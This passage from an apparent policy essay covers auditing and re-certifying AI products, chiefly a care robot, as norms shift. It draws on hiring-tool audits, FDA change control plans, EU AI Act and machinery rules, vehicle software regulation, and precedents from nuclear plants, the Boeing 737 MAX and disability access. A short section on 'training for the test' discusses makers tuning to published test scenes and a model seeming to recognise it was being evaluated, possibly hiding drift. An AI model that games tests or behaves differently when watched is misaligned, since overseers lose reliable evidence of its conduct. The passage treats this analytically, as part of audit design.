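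Repeat audits were even patchier. Of the 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13. Some of these appeared to use data from the same period as the previous audit and so to add little new evidence. Some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed or how to interpret a change in its results.

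The results were hard to trust even within one year. More than half the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being compared, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assigned them to groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Some auditors had no real applicants to study and used randomly generated scores, which can't measure how a tool treats people.

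The rules contributed to these problems. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on those statistics, shows that this can underestimate bias. For example, half of each group could score above the median while one group gets all the highest scores and therefore all the interviews.

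In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

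A yearly deadline therefore achieves little unless somebody checks the work. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive, a ban on overwriting old audits, and a version number and data period in every report. An auditor of the care robot would need the same things to compare 2026 with 2031.

### Training for the test

A maker that knows the 400 scenes can train its robot on them, which raises the score but may not make the robot behave any better in the home. The auditor can make this harder by publishing half the scenes, chosen at random, and keeping the rest secret. If a version that scores 93% overall passes 97% of the published scenes but only 89% of the secret ones, its maker has probably trained it on the published scenes.

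A maker might also push for label changes that favour its new version. Scoring the old version again with the new labels helps to expose this, because the old version's score will usually rise too wherever it behaves like the new one.

Some models can recognise a test even when nobody has cheated. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know it was being evaluated. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, which is some reassurance about accidental drift but little evidence about a model that hides drift on purpose. Scenes taken unpredictably from the robot's real work, with residents' consent, are harder to recognise as tests.

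### A panel chosen by the maker

A maker can also get a better score by choosing whom to ask. A version might score 96% against relatives' judgments and 84% against residents', and a company that sells mainly to relatives would rather publish the 96%. The auditor should choose the groups before anyone runs the robot, and publish a score for each. When a scene involves washing or lifting someone, the residents' score should count most, because the robot touches their bodies.

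An outsider who picks the panel may not be neutral if the maker is paying. Gerchick and colleagues note concerns that companies can capture their auditors. A group of nursing homes could reduce that risk by recruiting and paying for a shared panel. Each home could then add its own questions.

### Distance and touch

A written scene can show whether a robot would knock, but not how fast it would then roll towards the bed. Kaplan's questions are all chat prompts, so they test only the model's description of what it would do. In a robot, the language model may select the right action while the control software carries it out too abruptly. A video shows more of the movement, but viewers can't feel how firmly the robot grips someone's arm.

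Reference norms for physical conduct should therefore include measurements. In 2026 the auditor could have the robot approach volunteers, who press a button when it is close enough, and repeat the trial with new volunteers in 2031. If the typical distance at which they press it grows from 80 to 110 centimetres, a robot that always stops at 90 was acceptable in 2026 but comes too close in 2031. Similar trials could cover speed, grip and how long the robot waits for an answer before touching someone.

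Both versions need to run on the same hardware, since a worn brake could be mistaken for a change in how the robot treats people. The trials are also slow. If the robot makes 40 approaches and none is too close, the true rate of bad approaches could still be as high as 7.5% (3 ÷ 40). Frail residents can't repeat a lift 40 times for an auditor, and some people with dementia can't consent to take part. For them, the auditor has to rely on the distances and forces the robot records during ordinary care, and on staff who notice when somebody flinches.

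## Re-certification when the product changes

An audit may show that a new version of the care robot suits residents better, but the home might still need an official decision before using it. Regulators approve a product as its maker described it on a particular date, and they review that approval if the product changes enough. Most regimes judge a change by its effect on safety or purpose, so an update to a robot's manners may or may not require a new review.

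Suppose the home wants three changes in 2034: the robot should use surnames, switch off its camera while visitors are in the room, and wait for an answer before it steadies somebody. Using surnames changes only what the robot says. But with the camera off, it may miss a fall, and waiting for an answer delays its help.

### Europe's general rule for products

The "Blue Guide", the European Commission's handbook on product rules, sets out when a modified product counts as new, and several newer laws have similar tests. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also bring a new kind of hazard or a higher risk. The maker of a product that counts as new has to assess it again, but can reuse tests and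 documents for anything the change doesn't affect. Software updates count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

A maker who fits a robot with a stronger motor doesn't need to retest the microphone. It is harder to tell what stays the same after a language model is retrained, because the same weights may control both how the robot greets people and when it offers an arm. Adding a written rule about surnames doesn't change the weights, so it is much easier for the maker to show what the change leaves unaffected.

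### Planned changes to American medical devices

In the United States, a robot sold to keep patients steady may be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise. Many devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Novel devices of low or moderate risk take the De Novo route, and the riskiest need premarket approval. After a 510(k) clearance, the maker needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that gives the device a major new use.

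A maker that often retrains its AI could have to file one submission after another. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA authorise future changes together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The right-hand column applies them to an invented plan for the robot's waiting time.

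| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out | The care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Each change, specifically enough to test | The robot may wait between one and four seconds for an answer |
| Method | How the maker will develop, test and release the change | 200 trials at the new setting, and no release if the robot misses more stumbles than before |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the maker will limit the risks | Waiting respects residents but delays help, so the robot skips it when somebody is already falling |

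Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release the planned changes without another submission, as long as it follows the stated method. The device must keep its intended use, and the ordinary test applies to any change outside the plan. The changes can differ between sites, so a plan could let two nursing homes choose different waiting times.

The FDA's guidance doesn't give the number of devices with an authorised plan. That number would help show whether makers find the extra work worthwhile.

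### Software updates in approved cars

EU members and many other countries approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation 156 governs later changes to the vehicle's software. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. It must then record whether each update affects an approved system or adds functions the car lacked at registration. If an approved system no longer matches its approval, the manufacturer goes back to the approval authority, which can extend the approval or require new tests.

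The regulation also introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so steering software, which falls under Regulation 79, has an R79SWIN. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval. The manufacturer keeps a list of the software that the number covers. The number has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same number may therefore behave differently, and an auditor investigating a complaint about a car's inconsiderate driving would still need its full version record.

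In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards instead of getting type approval from a government authority. Waymo therefore didn't need such approval to make its San Francisco cars more assertive.

The first global rules for fully automated driving date from June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), they require a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

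On 24 June, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving systems. The first, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval. They have six months from the official notice to object, so it can't take effect before late December 2026. Even then, it won't bind countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet, according to the notice (United Nations, 2026). The second, a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed both texts but called them the beginning of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

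A change in driving manners could easily reopen an approval of this kind. If an update made a car roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, the manufacturer would have to check that the safety case still held. An update to how the car greets passengers would not require that check. The rules don't apply to care robots, although expert groups have named delivery robots as a possible future category, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

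### Robots as machinery in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and machinery placed on the market before then must comply with the 2006 Machinery Directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The Directive therefore covers the home's robot, which was bought in 2026. If somebody substantially modifies the robot in 2034, it would count as a new machine and come under the Regulation.

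European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a substantial modification by four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

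Whoever makes such a change, which could be the nursing home itself, takes on the manufacturer's duties. These include a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets EU requirements. Private owners such as Mrs Hansen are exempt when they modify their own machines for their own use.

The last condition sets a high threshold, because a change can make a robot somewhat more dangerous without requiring a new guard. Even so, the German machine component maker item advises owners to assess each change beforehand, because a seemingly minor one can turn out to be substantial.

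Technical standards should make these assessments easier, but some of the most relevant ones aren't ready. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (September 2026), a French summary of a buyer's guide, reported that none of the five ISO standards for humanoid and legged robots examined in the guide had been published. ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance, had no publication date. The new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was in its final approval stage, and the 2014 edition remains available. ISO 13482 is more relevant to the care robot than ISO 25785-1 because the care robot has wheels.

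Makers can sell robots without these standards, but they have to make their own case that a design is safe, and make it again after a substantial change. Even a finished standard wouldn't settle questions of manners. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer dealt with standards or social and ethical questions.

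### The EU AI Act and its new timetable

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in products that an outside body must assess under EU safety law. In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
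|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act outside the high-risk rules |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

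Missing standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the required standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament keeps up to date.

The rules for the care robot depend on what its maker sells it for. If it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, the high-risk requirements apply directly from August 2028. If it is only a machine, the Omnibus exempts it from most of them, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by the same date.

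In either case, the AI counts as high-risk by this route only if it is a safety component or the whole product. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the law, shows that AI used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A separate program that chooses forms of address should therefore not count as high-risk by this route, but a single model that both greets residents and decides when to steady them probably would. A maker who expects manners to change therefore has a good legal reason to keep those functions separate.

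Learning from residents' faces could also make the robot high-risk, because emotion recognition is one of the listed uses. The Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a tone of voice. Inferring from Mr Berg's frown that he dislikes being called by his surname may fit that definition, but recording his spoken objection should not. The Act already bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so the robot shouldn't learn how to behave from nurses' facial expressions.

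### Substantial modification of an AI system

Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is substantial if the first conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed. A substantially changed system needs a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, this applies even if the current user keeps using the system, so a robot already working in a nursing home is not exempt.

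Under the same article, when a system keeps learning after release, changes in its performance don't count as substantial if the provider (the company responsible for the system) determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. To meet this condition, the provider has to state how far the robot's behaviour may change.

CERRE shows how uncertain the threshold is through an invented company that uses AI to rank job applicants. Extending the tool from applicants to employees seeking promotion, with new data and video analysis, would probably be substantial. Several smaller changes are less clear:

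- The company retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- Staff change the scoring weights in a settings menu that the seller provided.
- The seller replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

Each case has a counterpart in the care robot: annual training on fresh ratings, a manager's run-time rule, and a new model in an old machine. The case of the scoring weights matters most for the home, because it suggests that a system's risks can change even when its code and training data don't. CERRE includes system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may affect compliance. A sentence about surnames doesn't unlock any. But if the home wrote a sentence telling the robot to recommend doses of medicine, that could give the robot a new purpose and make the home the provider, with all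 the provider's duties.

Changing one system can also cause problems in other systems that have not changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital's AI estimates the risk of an operation, and a second AI uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update improves the risk estimates for elderly patients, but the alarm system now receives numbers that its maker never tested it on. If the nursing home's night alarm relies on the robot's camera, a new rule about visits could weaken the alarm in the same way.

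Between assessments, a provider must collect and analyse data on how its high-risk system performs throughout its life. This post-market monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the legal requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The provider is not required to ask whether residents have come to find the robot rude, but it could add that question to its monitoring plan.

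### Whether a change of manners counts

The table shows how the three changes would probably fare if the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, no advance plan exists, and each change needs new software rather than an existing setting.

| Change | US medical device | EU machinery | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | No new submission | Not substantial | Not substantial |
| Camera off during visits | New submission likely if detecting falls is part of the device's authorised use | Substantial only if the robot also steers by that camera and needs a new protective device | Substantial if it affects compliance, for example because the robot detects falls less accurately |
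| Waiting before touching | New submission likely, because help comes later | Probably not substantial | Possibly substantial, depending on the effect on safety |

In most cases, a change in the robot's manners requires re-certification only if it also changes something the regulator already measures. The home can therefore switch to surnames in an afternoon. But a maker could also release an update that makes the robot condescending to everybody without reopening any approval, so the home still needs its own audit.

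Equal treatment is a partial exception. CERRE lists bias among the properties that could make a change substantial under the AI Act. An update that gave a resident's husband less privacy than a wife might count as substantial, even if the maker called it an adjustment to local manners.

The legal position also depends on how people make the change. If the robot left the factory with a lens shutter and an approved "visitor" setting, visitors who use them in 2034 aren't modifying the product. If the maker has to retrain the model to get the same result, it may have to show that the robot still detects falls at other times. Flexibility in use, one of the design features van de Poel proposed, therefore has a legal advantage as well as a practical one.

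### Re-approval costs as a brake on updating

CERRE warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" could discourage companies from improving their systems for fear of another round of compliance work. It wants the rule to exclude routine updates. The argument is plausible, but it is not based on a measured effect, and it suits the industry. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series, although CERRE says its author worked independently.

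A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that each re-approval costs c, that the harm from outdated norms grows by h a year for every year since the last update, and that the maker updates every T years. Then:

average cost per year = c ÷ T + h × T ÷ 2

The cost is lowest when T = √(2c ÷ h). If re-approval costs €200,000 and h is €100,000, the maker should update every two years. If re-approval costs four times as much, the best interval doubles to four years.

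The interval also depends on who bears the harm. Residents put up with the outdated manners, while the maker notices only lost sales and complaints. If the maker bears a quarter of the harm, it will set h at €25,000 and wait four years even when re-approval costs only €200,000. These figures are invented, and manners don't become outdated this steadily, but the calculation suggests making re-approval cheaper and using contracts that make outdated manners costly to the maker.

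Makers of older systems have a further reason to avoid changing a design. The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to systems already on the market when those requirements begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. The European Union clarified in 2026 that the exemption covers a whole type and model once a single unit is lawfully on the market.

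If the care robot is a medical device, a maker that sells one in July 2028 could therefore keep selling identical robots in 2032 without meeting the requirements. If the maker significantly changes the robot in 2030, it must meet them all. Makers of robots for public authorities have less to gain by waiting, since those robots must comply by August 2030 even without a significant change.

Most changes in manners won't incur these costs, because they don't reopen an approval. The costs fall on updates to norms about touch, distance and monitoring, which also matter most to a resident who depends on the robot to stand up. Even when an update wouldn't reopen an approval, a cautious maker may hold it back if it can't tell whether a regulator would agree that the change is minor. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines, and CERRE suggests that they list examples of changes that do and don't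 reopen an approval.

### Approving norm changes in advance

A plan approved in advance could remove much of this burden. In 2026 the maker could ask the regulator to approve a range of settings: a wait of one to four seconds before touching, a stopping distance of 80 to 130 centimetres, and a camera that stays on, turns on at the sound of a fall, or stays off during visits. The regulator would only need to decide whether every setting is safe. The home could then choose among them as its norms change, after asking a panel of residents, staff and visitors. This division makes sense because a medical-device regulator knows how to assess falls but has no special authority on politeness.

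The settings can affect one another. A four-second wait may be safe with the camera on, and turning the camera off may be safe if the robot responds at once, but the two together could leave a resident on the floor. Four waiting times, three camera settings and six distances make 72 combinations. Testing each one 40 times would take 2,880 trials, and 40 trials per combination are still too few to rule out rare failures. The maker would have to concentrate on the riskiest combinations and exclude any it couldn't test properly.

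The range should also extend above and below the 2026 setting. A maker who assumes people will want ever more distance from robots may find they want less, just as forecasts of falling bias in the United States were wrong about the direction of change after 2020.

Small changes can also add up. If the maker lengthens the wait by half a second every year from 2027 to 2034, no single update looks dangerous, but by 2034 the robot waits four seconds longer. Fixed limits in the plan would catch this. For updates outside any plan, CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of minor changes has become substantial, though it concedes that such checks would add costs.

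A plan works best when people want more or less of something the maker already knew about, such as distance or quiet. It can't specify tests for a value nobody has raised yet. By 2034, families might expect the robot to explain why it acted, or residents might no longer want machines to touch them. Adding explanations might require a new model, and a robot that no longer steadies people would have a different purpose. The FDA can't judge the risk of a planned change without knowing what the change is, so it couldn't assess a clause allowing "any change that society comes to expect."

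## Re-certification when the standard moves and the product does not

If nobody modifies the care robot between 2026 and 2034, rules about changed products will hardly affect it, even if people come to expect much more of it. Owners of old reactors, aircraft and buildings have faced the same problem for decades. Lawmakers can grandfather an old product, which means letting it keep to the rules in force when regulators approved it, or require a retrofit, which means changing it to meet newer rules. Most industries have some of each.

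### Nuclear plants

In August 2024, about 33% of the world's nuclear power plants had been running for more than 40 years and about 68% for more than 30, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2024). Safety standards have risen since engineers designed these plants. Many countries therefore require a periodic safety review, which the IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes as comprehensive and typically done every ten years. In a draft revision of that guide, the IAEA (2025) explains that the review compares a plant's design and operation with current standards and supplements routine inspections.

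The operator first compares the plant with today's standards under headings such as design, ageing and human factors, and lists the shortfalls. For each shortfall, it proposes an upgrade or explains why no reasonable upgrade exists and why the plant is safe enough without one. The regulator then decides whether the plant may keep running and on what conditions.

France has applied this to a whole generation of reactors. In February 2021 its nuclear regulator set the conditions under which the utility EDF could run its 32 oldest reactors past 40 years. The review took the EPR, a much newer design, as its reference point, and EDF had to bring the old reactors closer to that design without fully matching it. The required changes included preparing the reactor buildings to hold and cool a melted core, and EDF could do the work in stages.

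In the United States, the burden of proof is on the regulator. The nuclear regulator can generally order an upgrade only after showing that the upgrade would make a plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost, unless the plant needs it for adequate protection. In France, an operator that wants to leave a gap has to defend it. The difference matters for the care robot because gaps in its manners will tend to stay if someone else has to prove that each one is worth fixing.

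### Aircraft in service and new versions of old designs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which records the rules the design had to meet. The FAA has two main ways to require more of a design after approving it.

An airworthiness directive is a binding order about aircraft already in service. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, and nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. A directive deals with one danger and doesn't bring the rest of the aircraft up to current standards. If a change would improve safety but the aircraft isn't unsafe now, the certificate holder "may" submit it for approval under the US federal regulations on eCFR, but doesn't have to.

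The other is the changed-product rule, which applies when a manufacturer wants to alter an approved design. An older wording, reproduced in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), usually let the manufacturer choose between the rules named in the original certificate and the current ones. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) tightened the rule because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly modifying old ones.

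The manufacturer now has to meet the rules in force when it applies for the change. But eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* allows it to use older ones in four situations:

- The FAA finds that the change isn't significant.
- The change doesn't affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- Meeting the newer rule would add little to safety.
- Meeting the newer rule would be impractical.

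The rule limits these exceptions. The FAA has to judge a change together with earlier relevant changes, which makes it harder to redesign an aircraft in small steps. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval. An application for a large passenger aircraft also lasts only five years, so a manufacturer can't apply early to keep the old rules indefinitely.

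The FAA's rule for changed products covers only the change and the areas it affects. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) confirms that the agency never meant manufacturers to recertify the whole aircraft.

### The Boeing 737

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 as an amendment to the same type certificate. The MAX had new engines and many other new parts, but it kept much of the older cockpit design, which reduced the training existing 737 pilots would need.

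In 2010 the FAA updated its rules on cockpit alerts, which tell pilots what has gone wrong and how urgently to respond. Boeing obtained an exception to parts of those rules for the 737 MAX, arguing that full compliance would be impractical and would cost more than $10 billion.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, so the MAX's exception from modern alerting rules was not the main cause. But American accident investigators found that Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would cope with all the alerts such a sensor failure could set off at once, which is the kind of problem those rules address.

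After grounding the MAX, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive in November 2020 that required new flight-control software before the aircraft could carry passengers again. Congress also set a December 2022 deadline, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern alerting system. When two more versions of the MAX were about to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add certain improvements and later retrofit the MAX aircraft already flying with the same improvements.

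The directive worked quickly on a known and deadly fault. The changed-product rule was much weaker, because the old cockpit became more expensive to replace every year as hundreds of airlines and thousands of pilots came to depend on it. A robot maker that sold slightly altered versions of a 2026 design until 2040 could build up the same kind of argument against replacing it.

### Medical devices in the EU

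An EU certificate for a medical device lasts at most five years. To renew it, the maker has to satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products. The body judges the device against the "state of the art", which means what specialists now generally accept as good practice rather than the most advanced technology. An unchanged device can therefore lose its certificate. Expiry mainly stops the maker from selling more devices, so a robot already working in a nursing home could stay in use.

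The EU greatly strained this system when it replaced its older device laws with a stricter regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Makers needed new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that shortages followed, that makers withdrew some critical devices and that the EU extended the transition periods several times. A European Commission evaluation found that the new rules had made devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost.

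These shortages are weaker evidence against five-year certificates than they may seem, because thousands of older devices had to meet stricter requirements at about the same time and there were too few notified bodies to assess them. Ordinary renewals, spread over many years, might have caused far less trouble.

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed removing the five-year maximum for certificates. Notified bodies would instead review devices periodically while the certificate stayed valid, with closer reviews for riskier devices. They could still set a time limit if they had good reason to, according to a UK government summary. The reviews would consider changes in the state of the art, according to Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity*, so older devices would still be assessed against newer expectations.

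The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text. In June the Council, which represents the member governments, had not yet agreed its own position and expected the full Parliament to vote in early 2027.

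Opinions on fixed recertification of medical devices largely follow financial and organisational interests. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, calls it an artificial bottleneck. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warns that fewer independent checks could endanger patients, though its members earn money from such checks. As a compromise, the consumer organisation BEUC (2026) proposes that the first certificate last up to five years, after which a device that passed its reassessment could receive an unlimited one.

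Whether a certificate expires affects who has to act. A maker that does nothing loses the right to sell when its certificate expires, but if the certificate stays valid, the maker can keep selling until a notified body finds a problem and intervenes. Periodic reviews can work as well as expiry only if the reviewer has the staff to carry them out and is willing to suspend a certificate.

In the consultation behind the proposal, lawmakers heard mostly from business. Of 427 submissions, 260 came from companies and business associations and one came from a consumer organisation. If a regulator consulted in the same way about a care robot's manners, it would learn a lot about compliance costs but little about what residents dislike.

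### Access for disabled people

Building rules are the most useful comparison because they turned a social norm into a technical requirement. For much of the 20th century, few Americans thought a shop owner did anything wrong by having steps at the door. Disabled people campaigned to change that, and in March 1990 some of them left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol. Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) that summer.

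Officials then had to turn equal access into measurements. Under the 1991 standards, a control such as a light switch could be up to 54 inches (137 cm) from the floor if somebody in a wheelchair could reach it from the side. The 2010 standards lowered the limit to 48 inches (122 cm), and an inspector can check either limit with a tape measure.

The duties depend on a building's age. New buildings must meet the current standards in full. When owners alter part of an older building, they have to make that part accessible as far as feasible. Owners of shops, hotels and other businesses open to the public also have to remove existing barriers when this is "readily achievable", meaning possible without much difficulty or expense. A large hotel chain may therefore have to build a ramp that a small café can't afford.

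The 2010 standards also included a safe harbour, under which a switch at 54 inches that met the 1991 standards can stay until the owner alters it. But the safe harbour doesn't cover things the 1991 standards never dealt with, such as swimming pools, so hotels had to consider adding lifts to pools they had built years before. This distinction would suit the care robot, because an owner who met an explicit standard in good faith has a stronger claim to an exemption than one who never had to consider the issue.

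New York's subway shows how long grandfathering can last. The ADA required transit agencies to adapt certain key stations and any they altered, but let most existing stations stay as they were. In 2022, when only about a quarter of New York's stations were accessible, the transit authority settled lawsuits by disability groups. It agreed to make at least 95% of the remaining stations accessible by 2055, which is 65 years after Congress passed the law. Digging lift shafts under a city is expensive, but the delay kept people who couldn't use the stairs out of most stations.

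The four systems differ in what triggers a review and how much they leave alone.

| Arrangement | When newer standards apply | What can stay as it was | Outcome of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety review | Usually every ten years | Gaps the operator can justify | France let 32 old reactors run on, with upgrades |
| Aviation rules | When the FAA finds a danger, or the maker changes the design | Unaffected areas, and changes that are impractical or add little safety | The 737 MAX kept an older alerting system |
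| EU device certificates | At renewal, at most every five years | Devices already in use | Shortages, repeated extensions and a proposal to end fixed terms |
| ADA access rules | On new building or alteration, or when removing a barrier is readily achievable | Features that met the 1991 standards, and most old stations | New York has until 2055 to adapt most of its subway |

### The date at which the law judges a product

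Suppose a care robot grips a resident's arm without waiting for an answer, a practice everyone accepted in 2026. In 2034 a startled resident pulls away, falls and breaks a hip. Whether the robot was defective may depend on which year's expectations a court applies.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including when the product went on the market or, if the maker kept control of it afterwards, when the maker gave up that control.

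Under the Directive, a maker keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through another company. The makers of most networked robots would meet that test. If the maker could still update the robot in 2034, the injured resident could argue that the expectations of 2034 apply. A maker that stops sending updates but keeps the digital keys needed to install them might still have control, though no court has yet decided such a case.

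The maker can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It can't use that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one, or a better update, came out later. The resident's lawyer would have to show that people were entitled to expect a robot to wait, and the existence of a newer model that waits wouldn't be enough on its own. An audit's dated panel judgments could help here.

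Version records also matter because a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds if the resident presents a plausible claim. If the maker does not, the court presumes that the robot was defective, although the maker can try to rebut this.

The Directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products that went on the market that day under neither the Directive nor the old law. The EU corrected this in May 2026. If the nursing home's robot went on the market before 9 December, it will fall under the old law, from 1985. Under that law, courts judge a product as of the time its maker put it into circulation, which favours applying the norms of 2026.

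Even the new Directive does not cover the full life of a robot that works for 12 years, because the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. A resident injured in 2038 by a robot sold in early 2027 would have no claim under the Directive, unless a substantial modification had restarted the ten years. This gives makers another reason to avoid substantial modifications late in a robot's life.

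The Directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, including injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. If a robot humiliated residents for eight years without making anyone ill, they would have no claim. Liability can therefore change with norms about touch and distance, but almost certainly not with norms about names.

### How far the comparison holds

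Safety standards are written down, and most describe something physical that inspectors can measure and agree on, such as the height of a switch. Social norms are harder to assess because two residents may disagree about whether a greeting is too familiar. A panel's dated judgments can replace a written standard, but the panel has no legal authority.

Safety standards mostly rise, and a stronger containment building is still useful if regulators later relax the rules. Social norms, however, can reverse, as American attitudes did after 2020, so a duty to match current opinion should cover forms of address but not the fixed minimum of basic rights.

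Regulators can also defer to engineers about how likely a pump is to fail, but they have no comparable experts on manners. Access for disabled people shows that lawmakers can settle a contested norm, but doing so took years of campaigning and an act of Congress. Even then, officials could write measurements only for things that can be measured, such as ramps, and a restaurant with a perfect ramp can still have a waiter who speaks only to the wheelchair user's companion.

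It is expensive for airlines to replace cockpits and for New York to add lifts, but a nursing home can change a robot's written rules in minutes. A robot maker that calls a change of manners "impractical" therefore has a much weaker case than Boeing had, unless the change needs new hardware or new safety tests.

### A review for the care robot

Three features of these systems would work for manners as well as safety: a fixed review date, a named body that decides, and a duty to justify any remaining gap.

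The robot has to be reviewed more often than a nuclear plant, which runs for 40 to 60 years and is reviewed every ten. The same share of the robot's 12 years is two to three years. Neither the maker nor the manager should carry out the review, since both would have to pay for improvements. No public regulator currently has the job of judging a robot's manners, so the home could name a residents' council and an outside auditor as reviewers in its contract with the maker.

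The duty to justify gaps would produce a short public list. An invented one from a review in 2031 might look like this:

| Gap | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot uses first names | Fix it today | One written rule is enough |
| Visitors can't tell whether the camera is off | Fit a lens shutter within six months | The part is cheap, and staff can cover the lens until then |
| The robot doesn't wait before steadying somebody | Keep this until 2033 for residents who agree | The maker hasn't shown that waiting is safe |
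| The robot can't explain why it acted | Keep this until 2033 | Its computer can't run a newer model |

Each exception expires at the next review, and the maker then has to defend it again. The reviewers should also consider all the exceptions together, just as the FAA must consider a series of design changes together. Each one may be reasonable on its own, but a robot that needs ten has probably reached the end of its useful life, even if its motors still work.
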